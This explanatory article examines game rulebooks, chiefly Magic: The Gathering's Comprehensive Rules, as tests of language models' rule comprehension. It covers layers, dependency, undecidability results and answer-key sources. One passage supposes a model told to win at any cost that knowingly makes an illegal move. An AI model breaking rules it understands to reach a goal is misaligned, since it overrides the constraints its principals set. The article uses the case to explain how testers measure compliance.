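# Competitive Game Rulebooks as Tests of Rule-Following in Language Models

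## What a competitive game rulebook is, and why test models on one

A competitive game rulebook contains the full rules of a game that people play to win, written in enough detail that two strangers at a tournament can agree on what each move does. Chess needs only a few pages. Magic: The Gathering, the trading card game that Richard Garfield designed and Wizards of the Coast first published in 1993, needs more than three hundred pages of numbered rules, and the text on its tens of thousands of cards adds more. The publisher and the game's judges have also created a public record of rulings on how the rules apply to particular situations.

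Language models are programs that learn to predict what comes next in a text by training on very large amounts of writing. Their developers then train them further to answer questions and carry out instructions. People now give them work that depends on written rules, such as checking an insurance claim or applying a shop's refund policy. It is hard to tell from the outside whether a model does this work by reading the rules, partly because few everyday rule systems come with an answer key. Games seem to have one, so researchers have turned their rulebooks into tests.

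### The Magic rule system

At the centre stands a document that Wizards of the Coast calls the Comprehensive Rules. The edition of August 7, 2026 has 312 pages, according to metagame.info's *Magic: The Gathering Rulebook*, an online guide for players. The publisher has announced two revisions since August, the later one for a Star Trek set with a release date of November 13, 2026, as given in Wizards of the Coast's *Collecting Star Trek* (2026). Both add rules, so the current text is probably a little longer. Hardly anyone reads it through. The official download page, Wizards of the Coast's *Rules*, recommends it only for looking up specific questions and sends beginners to a short introduction instead. (There are exceptions. Eliana Rabinowitz, who now works on the rules at the company, learned the game by reading them, as she recounts in Wizards of the Coast's *Magic Rules Blog*.)

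The document has nine numbered sections and a glossary. The first digit of a rule's number gives its section, so rule 405 (the stack) is in section 4 (zones), and rule 601 (casting spells) is in section 6 (spells, abilities and effects). Digits and letters after the decimal point identify subrules, such as 508.4e. A player who disputes a move can therefore point to the exact sentence at issue, and a model can do the same if a tester asks it to cite the rule behind its answer.

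New cards are the main reason the text keeps growing. Rule 508.4e, for example, arrived with the Star Trek set because one card, Kira Nerys, Firebrand, lets creatures enter play already attacking by a mechanism that no earlier card had used, as Wizards of the Coast's *Star Trek Update Bulletin* explains. Other additions define ordinary words. Since autumn 2026, the rules have defined a creature as attacking a player "alone" when it is the only creature attacking that player, even if other creatures are attacking other players or that player's planeswalkers (a type of card that players can attack directly). Someone relying on everyday English could easily get this wrong. Some changes only correct wording or numbering, and some come late. MTG Wiki's *Comprehensive Rules/Changes* records that the card subtype Quintorius appeared on a card in one set but entered the rules only with a later one.

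Under rule 101.1 of Magic, a card takes precedence when its text directly contradicts the general rules, but it overrides only the rule that applies to that situation. For example, a player may normally play one land per turn. The card Exploration allows a second but leaves the other rules about lands unchanged. A related rule covers a common conflict between cards, giving precedence to an effect that says something can't happen over one that allows it. Much of Magic's difficulty comes from cards overriding rules, since almost any general statement about the game may have an exception printed on a card somewhere.

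The printed card, however, does not always show the card's current rules. Wizards of the Coast keeps the official wording of every card, called the Oracle text, in an online database called Gatherer, and this wording replaces the text on older copies. In autumn 2026, the company changed the Oracle text of an old card, Dragon Engine, to make it a Dragon, a type that does not appear on the printed card. Wizards of the Coast's *Reality Fracture Update Bulletin* explains that cards that strengthen Dragons now strengthen Dragon Engine, and that Karrthus, Tyrant of Jund, a card that takes control of all Dragons, now takes control of it too.

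With each set, the publisher also issues release notes that explain the new mechanics and give rulings on individual cards. Later rule changes may make some of this information out of date, according to a notice from Magic Judges, a site run by members of the game's judge community. The publisher explains the rule changes themselves less consistently. According to Magic Judges' *An Unofficial Innistrad Remastered Update Bulletin* (2025), the company stopped issuing regular summaries in the fall of 2023, and volunteers have written some of their own.

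Tournaments add another set of documents, which Magic Judges (2024) list alongside the game rules. Wizards of the Coast's *Magic: The Gathering Tournament Rules* (2026) covers how events are run, with the stated aim that they run the same way everywhere. The Infraction Procedure Guide sets penalties at competitive events, and a shorter guide, Judging at Regular, serves a similar purpose at casual ones. Judges apply these documents in person, and the game has a recognised procedure for answering players' questions. A player who is unsure raises a hand, a judge comes to the table and gives a ruling, and the player can appeal to the head judge.

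### One turn, step by step

A few mechanisms recur in tests on Magic, and one short turn is enough to show them. Ana has a creature on the table, Hill Giant, with power 3 (the damage it deals) and toughness 3 (the damage that destroys it). Her opponent, Ben, has an enchantment, Rest in Peace, which sends any card that would go to a graveyard to exile instead.

Every card is in some zone. The library is the deck a player draws from, and the hand holds the cards drawn. The battlefield holds creatures, lands and other lasting cards, and used or destroyed cards go to the graveyard. Exile is a separate pile from which cards seldom return. Ana begins her turn by untapping her cards, which means turning upright those she turned sideways to use earlier. She draws a card and plays a land, a Swamp. Ben cannot respond, because playing a land takes effect at once.

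Next she taps the Swamp for one black mana, the resource used to cast spells, and casts Unholy Strength on her Giant. If the spell takes effect, the Giant gets +2/+1 and becomes a 5/4. The spell first goes on the stack, a zone where spells and abilities wait to take effect. Ana then passes priority, the right to act at a given moment, which moves back and forth between the players. Ben uses it to cast Lightning Bolt, an instant that deals 3 damage, targeting the Giant. Both players then pass, and the Bolt takes effect first because it is on top of the stack.

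The Giant, still a 3/3, takes 3 damage. Before anyone can act again, the game makes a routine check and destroys any creature with damage equal to its toughness, including the Giant. The Giant would go to the graveyard, but Rest in Peace has a replacement effect, which swaps one event for another before the first can happen, so the Giant goes to exile instead. In Magic, "dying" means going from the battlefield to the graveyard, so the Giant has not died, and an ability that triggers when a creature dies would not trigger. Unholy Strength is still on the stack, but its target is gone, so it does nothing and also goes to exile.

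If Ben had waited until Unholy Strength was in play, the Giant would have had toughness 4 and survived. The bonus from Unholy Strength is a continuous effect, which lasts as long as its source remains. The 3 damage would have stayed on the Giant until the end of the turn, so if Ben had then destroyed Unholy Strength that turn, the Giant's toughness would have dropped back to 3 and it would have died. When several continuous effects apply to one creature, their order also matters, and the rules set that order through a system of layers.

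### Other kinds of rulebook

Yu-Gi-Oh!, another long-running card game with a large tournament scene, has a fairly short general rulebook and puts most of the detail on the cards. Since 2011, card text has followed strict conventions. Text before a colon gives the condition for using an effect, text before a semicolon gives what a player must give up or choose when using it, and the rest describes what happens when the effect resolves. Connecting words such as "then" and "also" have fixed meanings too. When the text doesn't settle a question, players turn to an official database where the publisher, Konami, answers questions about particular cards, most fully in Japanese. The rule behind an answer may not be stated anywhere in general form, so a reader has to infer it from cases, as a lawyer does with precedents.

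A typical board game comes with a rules booklet, and its rules only have to cover the pieces in the box. The booklet relies on pictures, worked examples and the players' good sense. If it leaves a gap, the publisher may post an FAQ or the designer may answer on a forum, but many gaps stay open because friends can agree on something and keep playing. A single booklet is a limited test compared with the Magic rules, but there are thousands of booklets, and a tester can choose a game so obscure that a model's training data probably contains little discussion of it.

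In a role-playing game such as Dungeons & Dragons, a referee decides what the written rules leave open. A player may say that her character swings across the hall on a chandelier, which no rule mentions. Under the general rules, she rolls a twenty-sided die, adds a number for the character's ability, and compares the total with a target set by the referee. Published guidance suggests a target of 10 for an easy task and 15 for a moderate one, but one referee may choose 10 and another 15 without either being wrong. A test can therefore check whether a model added the numbers correctly, but there is no single correct answer for the target.

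### What a test can measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which lets researchers compare models. Its ground truth is the answer the test counts as correct, together with the source that determines it. If the question is whether Ben's Bolt removes the Giant, the source might be a published ruling, a judge, or a rules engine, which is a program that tracks the state of a game, lists the legal moves and computes their results. Contamination occurs when a model's training data contains test questions, their answers or close variants of either. Players have discussed Magic in public for over thirty years, so a test question may already appear many times in a model's training data. A model that learned from older discussions that Karrthus does not take control of Dragon Engine, for example, would have been right until autumn 2026 but would be wrong now unless it consulted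 the new text.

Researchers also use "following the rules" for several different abilities. One is rule comprehension, the ability to correctly answer questions about how the rules apply to a given situation. For example, a model with this ability answers "no" when asked whether the Giant survives if Ben casts his Bolt in response to Unholy Strength.

Rule execution demands more of a model, which has to produce the correct next state of the game, or the complete list of legal moves, at every step. For example, it may have to show the Swamp tapped, two spells on the stack in the right order, and three cards in exile at the end. Someone who can explain any single interaction may still lose track of a long turn, because small error rates add up. A model that gets each step right 99 times in 100, with independent errors, completes a hundred steps without a mistake only about 37 times in 100.

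Rule compliance means following a rule the model already knows. Suppose a model is playing Ana's side with instructions to win at any cost. It has played its land for the turn, a second land would win the game, and the software doesn't prevent the move. If the model can state the one-land rule but plays the second land anyway, it understands the rule but fails to comply with it. A program that rejects every illegal move hides this failure because the attempt never takes effect, so a tester measuring compliance has to record attempted moves too.

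Strategic skill is the ability to choose well among legal moves. Ben could have kept his Bolt for a more dangerous creature or aimed it at Ana herself, and the rules don't specify which choice was best. A player can have this skill without being able to explain the rules. Chess programs have beaten world champions for decades, but a traditional one cannot answer a question about castling in words. Conversely, plenty of good judges are mediocre players. Winning or losing is therefore weak evidence of whether a model understands the rules.

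### The case for such tests, in six premises

Game rulebooks are attractive for testing how well models understand and reason from rules, partly because they are free, detailed and constantly maintained by people with no stake in the test results. The full argument for using them rests on six premises.

1. The rules settle most questions. For nearly any situation that can arise in play, the text must fix one outcome, or at least a definite set of permitted ones. If knowledgeable readers could reasonably disagree about much of it, a wrong answer might reflect a defect in the rulebook.

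2. Correct answers can be had independently of the tester. Somebody or something else, such as the publisher, a judge or a rules engine, has to supply the ground truth. Otherwise the score measures agreement with the tester's own reading of the rules.

3. The model must work the answers out and cannot simply recall them. This requires questions whose answers are absent from the training data, or a change to the rules that makes a memorised answer wrong.

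4. Rule skill can be separated from perception and strategy. A model that misreads a photograph of the table, or makes a poor but legal attack, has not misunderstood a rule, and the design of the test should keep such failures out of the score.

5. A right answer shows that the rules were used. On a yes-or-no question a guess succeeds half the time, and a model can also reach the right verdict from a general impression of how such cards behave. The premise is that the stated rules determined the answer, which researchers call faithful reasoning.

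6. The skill carries over to other rules. A good score on Magic is supposed to tell us something about how a model would handle a tax code, a hospital protocol or the written policy of the company that deploys it.

How many of these a tester needs depends on the conclusion they want to draw. A shop that wants a chatbot to settle disputes at its tournaments needs reliable answers to check it against, but a recalled answer works as well as a derived one until the rule changes. A researcher who reports that a model reasons from rules has to rule out recall and lucky guessing. Only a tester who extends the conclusion to contracts or statutes also needs the skill to carry over, and everything else on the list has to hold first.

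## When the rules settle a question

A question about a game is determinate when the rules and a full description of the situation yield exactly one answer. A full description includes the cards on the table, the order in which they entered play, the choices the players have already made, and the date, because the publisher keeps revising the rules. Some questions have several permitted answers because a player still has a choice to make or a coin flip hasn't been decided. A tester can use these too by asking for every permitted answer, such as every creature that a player may legally target.

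A rules question can have exactly one right answer even if an expert needs ten minutes to find it. Ward, Mills and colleagues (2020) mention in *AI solutions for drafting in Magic* that every significant Magic tournament employs judges to resolve frequent misunderstandings of the rules. The need for judges is weak evidence against the premise that the rules settle most questions, since players can only misunderstand a rule that has a correct reading. Working through a few hard cases gives better evidence.

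### Layers: the size of one creature

Ana controls Grizzly Bears, a 2/2 creature with no abilities. It has a +1/+1 counter on it, a marker that raises its power and toughness by 1 for as long as it stays there. She casts Giant Growth, which gives it +3/+3 until end of turn, so it is now 6/6. Ben responds to this sudden growth with Turn, a spell that gives a creature base power and toughness 0/1 until end of turn. (Turn also changes the creature's colour and type and removes its abilities, none of which matters here.)

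The Bears are 4/5, although most people first guess that the latest effect wins and makes them 0/1. Rule 613 of the Comprehensive Rules sorts continuous effects into seven layers: copying, control, text, types, colour, abilities, and power and toughness. The game starts from the printed card and applies the layers in that order. Rule 613.4 splits the last layer into four sublayers, which the game also applies in order.

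| Stage | What belongs there | What applies to the Bears | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Printed values | Grizzly Bears | 2/2 |
| 7a (613.4a) | Abilities that define a creature's own power or toughness | Nothing | 2/2 |
| 7b (613.4b) | Effects that set power or toughness, including base values | Turn | 0/1 |
| 7c (613.4c) | Increases and decreases, from effects or counters | The counter and Giant Growth | 4/5 |
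| 7d (613.4d) | Effects that switch power and toughness | Nothing | 4/5 |

The order in which effects began matters only within a sublayer. If two spells had each set the Bears' base power and toughness, the later one would have overridden the earlier, which probably explains the first guess. Someone who wrongly answers 0/1 has ignored the layers. A wrong answer of 1/2 may come from believing that a counter survives because it is a physical object, but that the spell's bonus does not.

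The question has one weakness. The Comprehensive Rules print a close relative of it as an example, with a creature called Gray Ogre, so a model may have memorised the pattern. (An edited rulebook that swapped 7b and 7c would make 0/1 the right answer.)

### Dependency: Blood Moon and Urborg

Sometimes the order of arrival gives the wrong result even within a single layer. Magic has five basic land types, each of which lets a land produce one colour of mana. A Swamp produces black and a Mountain produces red. Urborg, Tomb of Yawgmoth, a nonbasic land, makes every land a Swamp in addition to its other types. The enchantment Blood Moon turns all nonbasic lands into Mountains.

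Ana has Urborg and a basic Plains in play. Ben then casts Blood Moon. Can the Plains still produce black mana?

Under the rules, the Plains cannot produce black mana. A reader who applies the effects in order of arrival would conclude that it can, because Urborg first makes the Plains a Swamp as well, and Blood Moon then turns Urborg into a Mountain but does not affect the basic Plains. The correct answer follows from these steps.

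1. Both effects change land types, so both belong in layer 4 (rule 613.1d).

2. Within a layer, the game normally applies effects in timestamp order, oldest first (rule 613.7). Urborg's effect is older.

3. Rule 613.8 makes an exception for dependency. One effect depends on another in the same layer if applying the other would change the first effect's text or existence, what it applies to, or what it does. (A further condition, about abilities that define a card's own characteristics, makes no difference here.)

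4. Under rule 305.7, a land loses the abilities in its rules text when an effect sets its type to a basic land type. Applying Blood Moon therefore removes the ability that makes every land a Swamp, so Urborg's effect depends on Blood Moon's.

5. The reverse does not hold. Urborg gives lands an extra type but does not make any nonbasic land basic, so Blood Moon affects the same lands in the same way whether or not Urborg's effect has applied.

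6. The game applies a dependent effect only after the effect it depends on. Blood Moon goes first, Urborg becomes a Mountain with no other ability, and nothing remains to make the Plains a Swamp.

The Plains produces only white mana, and Urborg produces only red. If Blood Moon had entered play first, a careful reader who had never heard of dependency would have reached the same result, because Blood Moon would already have removed Urborg's ability. Only the version with Urborg first shows whether someone knows the dependency rule. When effects depend on each other in a circle, the rules apply them in timestamp order instead.

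Even these rules have changed. Until April 2020, the game applied counters in their own sublayer, and the sublayers had different numbers, beginning with 613.3. According to Wizards of the Coast's rules notes from that month, merging counters with other bonuses changed exactly one interaction. Phyrexian Ingester exiles a creature and grows by that creature's power and toughness, and the creature Skullbriar keeps its counters even in exile. Under the old order, the game calculated the Ingester's bonus before it applied Skullbriar's counter. Now the bonus depends on the counter, so the game applies the counter first and the Ingester gets a larger bonus.

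The bulletins for September and November 2026 list no change to rule 613. But according to Magic Judges' *Why Unofficial Update Bulletins?* (2026), the official bulletins often skip fixes for existing errors, so a tester who wants to be sure the rule didn't change has to compare the full texts of the rules.

### Games that contain a computer

Both examples end after a few steps. Other questions about the same game can't be solved by any general method. *Magic: The Gathering Is Turing Complete* (Churchill, Biderman and Herrick, 2019) proves this by building a computer out of Magic cards.

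The construction by Churchill and colleagues copies a Turing machine, an abstract computer with a tape of cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that reads one cell at a time. For each combination of symbol and internal state, a table of instructions specifies which symbol to write, which way to move, and which state to enter. A universal Turing machine can run any program. The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop, and in 1936 Alan Turing proved that no method can do this for every program. Churchill and colleagues arranged a game in which a player called Alice is certain to win if the machine stops and cannot win otherwise. A general method for predicting the winner would solve the halting problem, so no such method exists.

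The machine has 18 symbols and two states. Magic's rules don't arrange creatures in a row, so the construction represents the tape with creature tokens, which are creatures that effects create without a card. A token's creature type stands for its symbol, from Aetherborn for symbol 1 to Sliver for symbol 18, and its size gives its distance from the head. The token for the cell under the head is a 2/2. Green tokens represent the cells to the left, starting with a 3/3, and white tokens represent the cells to the right.

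Alice reads a cell by casting Infest, which gives every creature -2/-2 for the turn and kills only the 2/2 creature. The instruction table is 36 creatures, mostly copies of Rotlung Reanimator, a card that creates a Zombie whenever a Cleric dies. Other cards have replaced words in the copies' text, so that one, for example, creates a white 2/2 Sliver whenever an Aetherborn dies. This amounts to the instruction "on reading symbol 1, write symbol 18 and move left".

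The move takes two more spells. One puts two +1/+1 counters on every white token, and the other puts a -1/-1 counter on every creature. The new white Sliver grows to 3/3, which places it one cell to the right of the head. The nearest green token shrinks from 3/3 to 2/2 and becomes the cell under the head. The construction represents the machine's two states with phasing, an ability that makes a creature count as absent on alternate turns, so that only one set of instructions is active at each reading.

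Churchill's earlier versions of the machine relied on players accepting optional effects, so a player could break it by declining one. The 2019 version uses only mandatory effects. One enchantment forces Alice to cast the only card in her hand each turn, another returns that card to the bottom of her library, and neither player can attack. The machine works with tournament-legal decks.

The construction relies on the rules of Magic being clear, so the result is not evidence that they are unclear. The rules determine every step, and neither player has any decisions left to make. A tester can find out what the board looks like after ten turns by playing ten turns. No general method can determine who eventually wins on every possible board, although the winner is obvious on many particular boards.

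Churchill and colleagues conjecture that a program could always compute the next state from a position and a legal move, provided players write any numbers they choose in binary. They see no way to prove this without going through more than 20,000 cards. More surprisingly, they also conjecture that no algorithm can check whether an arbitrary move is legal. Neither conjecture affects a question like the one about the Bears, whose answer fits in a five-row table.

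Later work has extended the result. In *Magic: the Gathering is as Hard as Arithmetic*, Biderman (2020) altered the board so that players can enter numbers of their choice onto the tape, which makes finding a winning strategy at least as hard as deciding whether statements of arithmetic are true. *Riftbound is Turing Complete* (2026) concerns a newer card game from Riot Games.

### Hard moves and hard strategies

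Blocking is another reason that checking a single move can be slow. When Ana attacks, Ben chooses which of his creatures block. Some cards impose requirements ("blocks each combat if able") and others impose restrictions. Ben must obey every restriction and, within those limits, as many requirements as possible. In a small example from the Comprehensive Rules, Ana attacks with a creature that has menace, so it can be blocked only by two or more creatures. Ben has one creature that must block if able and one ordinary creature. He has to block with both, because that is the only way to satisfy the requirement without breaking the restriction.

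To confirm that a block is legal, a player has to know that no other block would satisfy more requirements. This check takes a moment with two creatures and is trivial on an ordinary board, but the number of combinations grows very fast as creatures are added. Churchill and colleagues report that Krishnendu Chatterjee and Rasmus Ibsen-Jensen proved this problem coNP-complete. In such a problem, one counterexample quickly shows that the answer is no, but no known method for confirming a yes stays fast on every large case. Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen also found that the difficulty disappears if players leave out either of two small groups of cards. Test designers who ask for complete lists of legal moves can therefore avoid this difficulty by choosing cards carefully.

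*Deciding Winning Strategies in Yu-Gi-Oh! TCG is Hard* (Nicolosi, Pisciotta and Bresolin, 2026) shows that no program can decide in general whether a given strategy, starting from a given position, wins whatever the opponent does. The researchers studied strategies because they found too little automatic behaviour in Yu-Gi-Oh! cards to copy the Magic construction. They encode a Turing machine's tape, head position and state as one number, which the player stores as counters on a card called Magical Citadel of Endymion. One loop of cards adds three counters each time round and can stop partway, while another removes five, so the player can reach any positive number. The strategy prescribes which number to store next.

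The proof assumes that players perform finitely many actions each turn and that the match has no time limit. It also needs a particular 43-card deck in a specific order, which is fine for a proof about what is possible but very unlikely to occur at a tournament. Nicolosi and colleagues then go further by letting the opponent choose a number whenever the first player asks for one. The question now covers every infinite sequence of replies, which makes it far harder than the halting problem.

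This result matters less for a rule test than the Magic result, because much of the difficulty comes from the strategy, which can be any computer program, and the cards mainly supply a counter with no upper limit. Like their predecessors, Nicolosi and colleagues conjecture that the result of a single legal move is computable. They consider this more plausible for Yu-Gi-Oh! than for Magic because its card effects are usually simpler and offer fewer choices, but they too would have to check more than 13,000 cards to prove it.

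### Where the rules run out

Testers face a more practical problem when the text gives no answer to a question, or gives one that nobody intended. Wizards of the Coast regularly finds such cases. The company's notes on the layer changes describe a new rule, 613.7c, which sets a counter's timestamp to the latest time at which anyone put a counter of that kind on the object. The notes also cover objects that receive timestamps at the same moment. The player taking the turn used to choose their order, so a question that left out this choice could have had two correct answers.

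A card's wording can also imply a result its designers didn't intend. The impending ability lets a player cast certain creatures for less mana if they wait several turns before the card becomes a creature. According to MTG Wiki, the old wording implied that a copy of such a spell would not be impending too, and Wizards of the Coast corrected it with the *Tarkir: Dragonstorm* set. A model that read the earlier text literally would have disagreed with a judge who knew what the designers meant, and it is not obvious which of them a test should mark wrong. In September 2026, the company also dealt with an old card, Sylvan Primordial, whose wording had left unclear how the Forests it finds should enter play.

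Other gaps lie in conventions that players share but the rules omit. Some cards require a player to choose a number, and Churchill and colleagues point out that the Comprehensive Rules don't specify how to express it. By custom, players can use any description they both accept. The researchers describe a position in which both players choose a number and the larger one wins the game. One player could write "2 to the power of 100" and the other "the longest that any program of a thousand characters can run before stopping". The second description defines a specific number once the players agree on a programming language, but no general method can compute such numbers, so the researchers insist on binary.

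Magic's rules settle most loops. Oblivion Ring is an enchantment that exiles another nonland permanent when it enters play and returns that permanent when the Ring leaves. If three Rings enter play one after another and there is nothing else to exile, each Ring that enters exiles the one already in play, which returns the third, and nobody can stop the cycle. Rule 104.4b makes such a game a draw. If a loop is optional, the player running it chooses how many times to repeat it, and play continues from there.

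Loops that involve chance cause more trouble. A player using one well-known deck would turn over their library again and again, reshuffling whenever a certain card appeared, until the cards they needed came up in a useful order. That would almost certainly happen eventually, but the player couldn't say after how many repetitions. The game rules alone would let the player keep shuffling, but the Tournament Rules don't let players skip ahead in such a loop, and they give the judge the final say on what counts as a loop.

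Judges have even more discretion after a player makes a mistake. Suppose Ana, in the turn described earlier, had put her Hill Giant into the graveyard even though Ben's Rest in Peace should have sent it to exile, and both players noticed two turns later. The Comprehensive Rules settle where the Giant should have gone, but the Infraction Procedure Guide covers what to do now. It lets a judge move a card to the correct zone if doing so causes only minor disruption, and two competent judges may disagree about what is minor.

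Judges can have more discretion at prerelease events, where players try a new set before its official release. They may apply rules that they only expect the company to adopt, as Magic Judges explain, so the right answer can depend on one judge's forecast. In role-playing games, such discretion is part of the design, as in the example of the swing on the chandelier.

### Conditions for a usable question

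None of these failures affects the examples of the Bears and the Plains, and a tester can avoid nearly all of them by writing questions that meet the six conditions below.

1. The question names the date of the rules and uses the current official card texts. In October 2026, for instance, Wizards of the Coast reversed an earlier decision about meld cards, pairs of cards that combine into a single larger one, as Walser (2026), in *WotC Quietly Reverses Rules Decision on Double Sided Cards*, reported. An answer key from the summer could now be wrong on that point.

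2. It describes everything that could affect the answer, including the order in which cards arrived, and rules out other relevant cards.

3. It fixes every choice and chance event that matters, or asks for all the permitted results.

4. It asks about a moment a known number of steps away. Asking who wins in the end is safe only when the end is close.

5. It assumes legal play and stays within the text of the game rules, so that the answer doesn't depend on a judge's remedy, a private convention or a guess at what the designers meant.

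6. The likely misreadings lead to different answers. A question can be perfectly determinate and still useless if someone who has misunderstood the rule gets it right.

"Does Blood Moon beat Urborg?" fails most of these. A usable version would be: "Under the rules in force on December 1, 2026, Ana controls Urborg, Tomb of Yawgmoth and one basic Plains. Ben casts Blood Moon a turn after Urborg entered play, and it takes effect. No other card in the game affects lands or mana. Which colours of mana can the Plains produce immediately afterwards?" The only correct answer is white, but a reader who applies the cards in the order they entered play will say white and black.

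## Where the correct answers come from

Ana's Plains produces only white mana because of rules 613.8 and 305.7, and someone had to interpret those rules to write "white" in the answer key. If the tester does this alone and a model disagrees with the key, the model's answer may be the correct one. Testers can use five outside sources.

| Source | Who decides | Cost to the tester | Typical failure | How errors come to light |
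|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher's rulings and release notes | The publisher's rules staff | Free to read | Rulings go out of date | Players and judges report them |
| Judge quizzes and certification questions | A judge or a judge organisation | Free if public | One author's misreading | Readers check the cited rules |
| Hired experts | The people the tester hires | Many hours of skilled work | Experts share a misreading | Two experts answer separately |
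| Rules engine | Its programmers | High to build, tiny per answer | One bug spoils many answers | Bug reports, or a second engine |
| Language model as grader | The model and whoever instructs it | Low | It shares errors with the model under test | People regrade a sample |

### The publisher

In September 2026, Wizards of the Coast introduced the three members of its rules team, Jess Dunks, Eliana Rabinowitz and Eric Levine, and explained that they maintain the Oracle text and the release notes. For example, according to the notes Levine compiled for a 2026 release, the rules for partner, an ability that lets a deck have two commanders, have hardly changed since it last appeared.

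This team has more authority than any other source because it can change a rule if it dislikes the result. In the game's early years, the staff did not always know the answers. Popverse reported that one of them recalled asking other people a question, adopting their answers and then changing the rules to match.

The publisher's documents don't all carry equal weight. Wizards of the Coast says in its September bulletin that the official rules take precedence over the bulletin's summary of them. It published its *Commander Masters Update Bulletin* while editors were still working on the rules, and warned that the final text might differ.

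At a tournament, the head judge makes the final decision on what a card means. The Oracle text corrects misprints such as the Portuguese version of Stoic Rebuttal, which Magic Judges say would do nothing as printed, but it can also contain mistakes. Players may not exploit these mistakes, and a head judge who discovers one may overrule the Oracle text, as head judges have done.

The bigger limit is that most published rulings concern one card at a time. With 20,000 cards there are about 200 million pairs, and the publisher can't have ruled on more than a tiny fraction of them. A tester who wants questions about unusual combinations therefore needs someone else to work out the answers.

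### Quizzes written by judges

The quizzes Matthee publishes on *The Name of the Rule*, an unofficial blog on the Magic Judges site, are written in the style of judge tests. Five of them, with 110 questions in total, cover sets released between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. *A Rules Quiz For Magic* (2025) has 25 questions on the Spider-Man set, and the Avatar quiz, also titled *A Rules Quiz For Magic* (2025), has 19. *A Rules Quiz for Lorwyn Eclipsed* (2026) has 24, *A Rules Quiz for Magic* (2026), on the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles set, has 20, and *A Rules Quiz for Secrets of Strixhaven* (2026) has 22.

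Each question describes a situation, gives the Oracle text of every card in it and usually offers five answers. Most questions have one correct answer, so a guess succeeds one time in five. Others require the reader to select every correct statement, with no partial credit. Five statements allow 31 possible selections, so a guess succeeds about 3% of the time.

Fixed conventions fill most of the gaps that could make a rules question ambiguous. The player whose turn it is always has a name beginning with A, and the opponent's begins with N. Anything the description leaves out is either absent from the game or irrelevant. Players have the mana they need, and all their actions are legal unless one of the answers is that an action is illegal.

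One question in the Ninja Turtles quiz shows how the answers work. Adam attacks with Doran, a creature that makes some of his creature spells cost one mana less. He then casts Raphael using an ability called sneak, which requires him to pay three mana and return an unblocked attacker to his hand. The question is whether he loses the discount if he returns Doran. He keeps it, because under rule 601.2f a player works out the total cost before paying any of it. Several wrong options assume he loses it. The published answer cites the rule for each step, so readers can check it.

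Another answer in the same quiz has less support. A player casts a creature called Donatello by paying its sneak cost, and it then becomes a copy of a creature called Karai. Karai has an ability that is stronger if "her sneak cost was paid this turn". According to the answer key, Donatello's payment counts, partly because nothing in the rules limits the check to one particular sneak cost. This argument is sensible, but it relies on the absence of a rule, which another judge might interpret differently. A tester could keep such a question only after a second judge independently reached the same answer.

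The quizzes display the dates of publication, last review and last update. Most also link to a comparison of the old and new Comprehensive Rules for readers to study first, though the Lorwyn Eclipsed quiz recommends the publisher's simpler overview instead. The displayed dates don't always match the website's records. The Spider-Man quiz displays October 1, 2025, for all three dates, but the website recorded a modification on February 17, 2026. The Avatar quiz displays November 20, 2025, but the recorded modification date is March 1, 2026. These changes may have been cosmetic, but a tester should save a copy of the page along with the answer.

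Judge organisations use the same style of question to certify judges and to keep them up to date. Some of their tests allow the internet, some allow only the rulebook and some allow neither. Anyone testing a language model has to make the same choice, because a test without the rulebook measures the model's memory as well as its reasoning. *JudgeCast #380 UWOTC Union with Eric Levine* (Prillaman, 2026) mentions a forthcoming announcement about a new Magic judge program, so certification may soon change.

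### MTG-Eval: 80,032 synthetic answers

Five quizzes are enough for a small test but not for training a model. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, jakeboggs, in *MTG-Eval*, offers 80,032 question-answer pairs for both training and testing. They come in three types of roughly equal size:

- 26,702 descriptions of what a card does, based on card texts.
- 27,104 rules questions, based on official rulings.
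- 26,226 questions about card combinations, based on Commander Spellbook, a fan database of such combinations.

The pairs are synthetic, which almost certainly means that a language model rewrote existing text as questions and answers. This is easier and safer than asking a model to work out rulings, since the model only has to preserve the meaning of the source text and doesn't need to understand the rules. But the dataset's documentation doesn't name the model or describe any check for errors. Its totals are also slightly inconsistent, with 76,011 training pairs and 4,001 test pairs adding up to 80,012.

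Rewriting also introduces errors. One question asks which cards a combination requires but names all four, so a model can answer by repeating the question. Another asks whether a player may choose not to untap creatures and lands during the active player's untap step. The ruling behind it evidently concerns a card that untaps them on other players' turns, but the question leaves that card out. A third asks what restriction applies when a player looks at the top card of the library with a certain planeswalker. The answer mentions "one restriction; see below" but ends without stating it.

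Some answers are also false. Vulshok Refugee has protection from red, which stops red sources from targeting, damaging, blocking or enchanting it. Its entry lists these effects correctly but wrongly adds that the creature is immune to anything red. A red spell that destroys every creature, such as Jokulhaups, would still destroy it because the spell neither targets nor damages it.

These examples show that accurate source material doesn't guarantee a usable test, though they don't establish an overall error rate, and most entries look sound. About a third of the pairs are about what a card does, and a model can answer those by recalling the card's text. The 27,104 questions based on rulings look more promising for measuring reasoning, but someone would need to check a sample first.

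### Experts, engines and graders

Hired experts can answer exactly the questions a tester wants to ask. LudoBench, a test on board games, used human annotators. But the work is slow: if two Magic judges each spend ten minutes on each of 200 questions, they need about 67 hours in total, plus time to resolve their disagreements.

Having two people answer separately catches most careless errors. Suppose each judge gets 5% of the questions wrong, independently of the other. Exactly one judge will be wrong on about 19 of the 200 questions, and a third judge can look at those. Both will be wrong on about one question in 400. Real judges don't err independently, because a tricky rule tends to mislead both in the same way. Their agreement is therefore less reassuring on hard questions than on easy ones.

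A rules engine takes a lot of work to build but can then answer millions of questions with little extra effort, including questions about combinations no one has considered. But its errors cluster, because a bug in one card's code affects every question involving that card. Even the publisher's own digital games, Magic Arena and Magic Online, have had bugs. According to Draftsim (2026), a card called Jumbo Cactuar broke Arena.

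A language model can grade answers in two ways. It can compare a free-text answer with a human-written key, which mostly requires matching different wordings of the same answer, such as "white only" and "it can't make black any more". Or it can judge the answer without a key, which requires it to get the rules right itself. MTG Bench, for example, uses OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as its grader. A grader without a key may well misread a rule in the same way as the model it is grading, especially if both were trained on the same discussions. It would then mark the mistake as correct, and the error would not be visible in the score.

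### Answers with an expiry date

The October 2026 decision on meld cards was the second change to the same rule. When these cards first appeared in 2016, the rules did not count them as double-faced cards. In 2023, Wizards of the Coast decided that they did count, partly because players found the distinction confusing and partly because new cards referred to double-faced cards. The latest change restored the original rule, again for clarity, as Walser reported. The correct answer to a test question about whether a meld card is double-faced therefore depends on which version of the rules the test uses.

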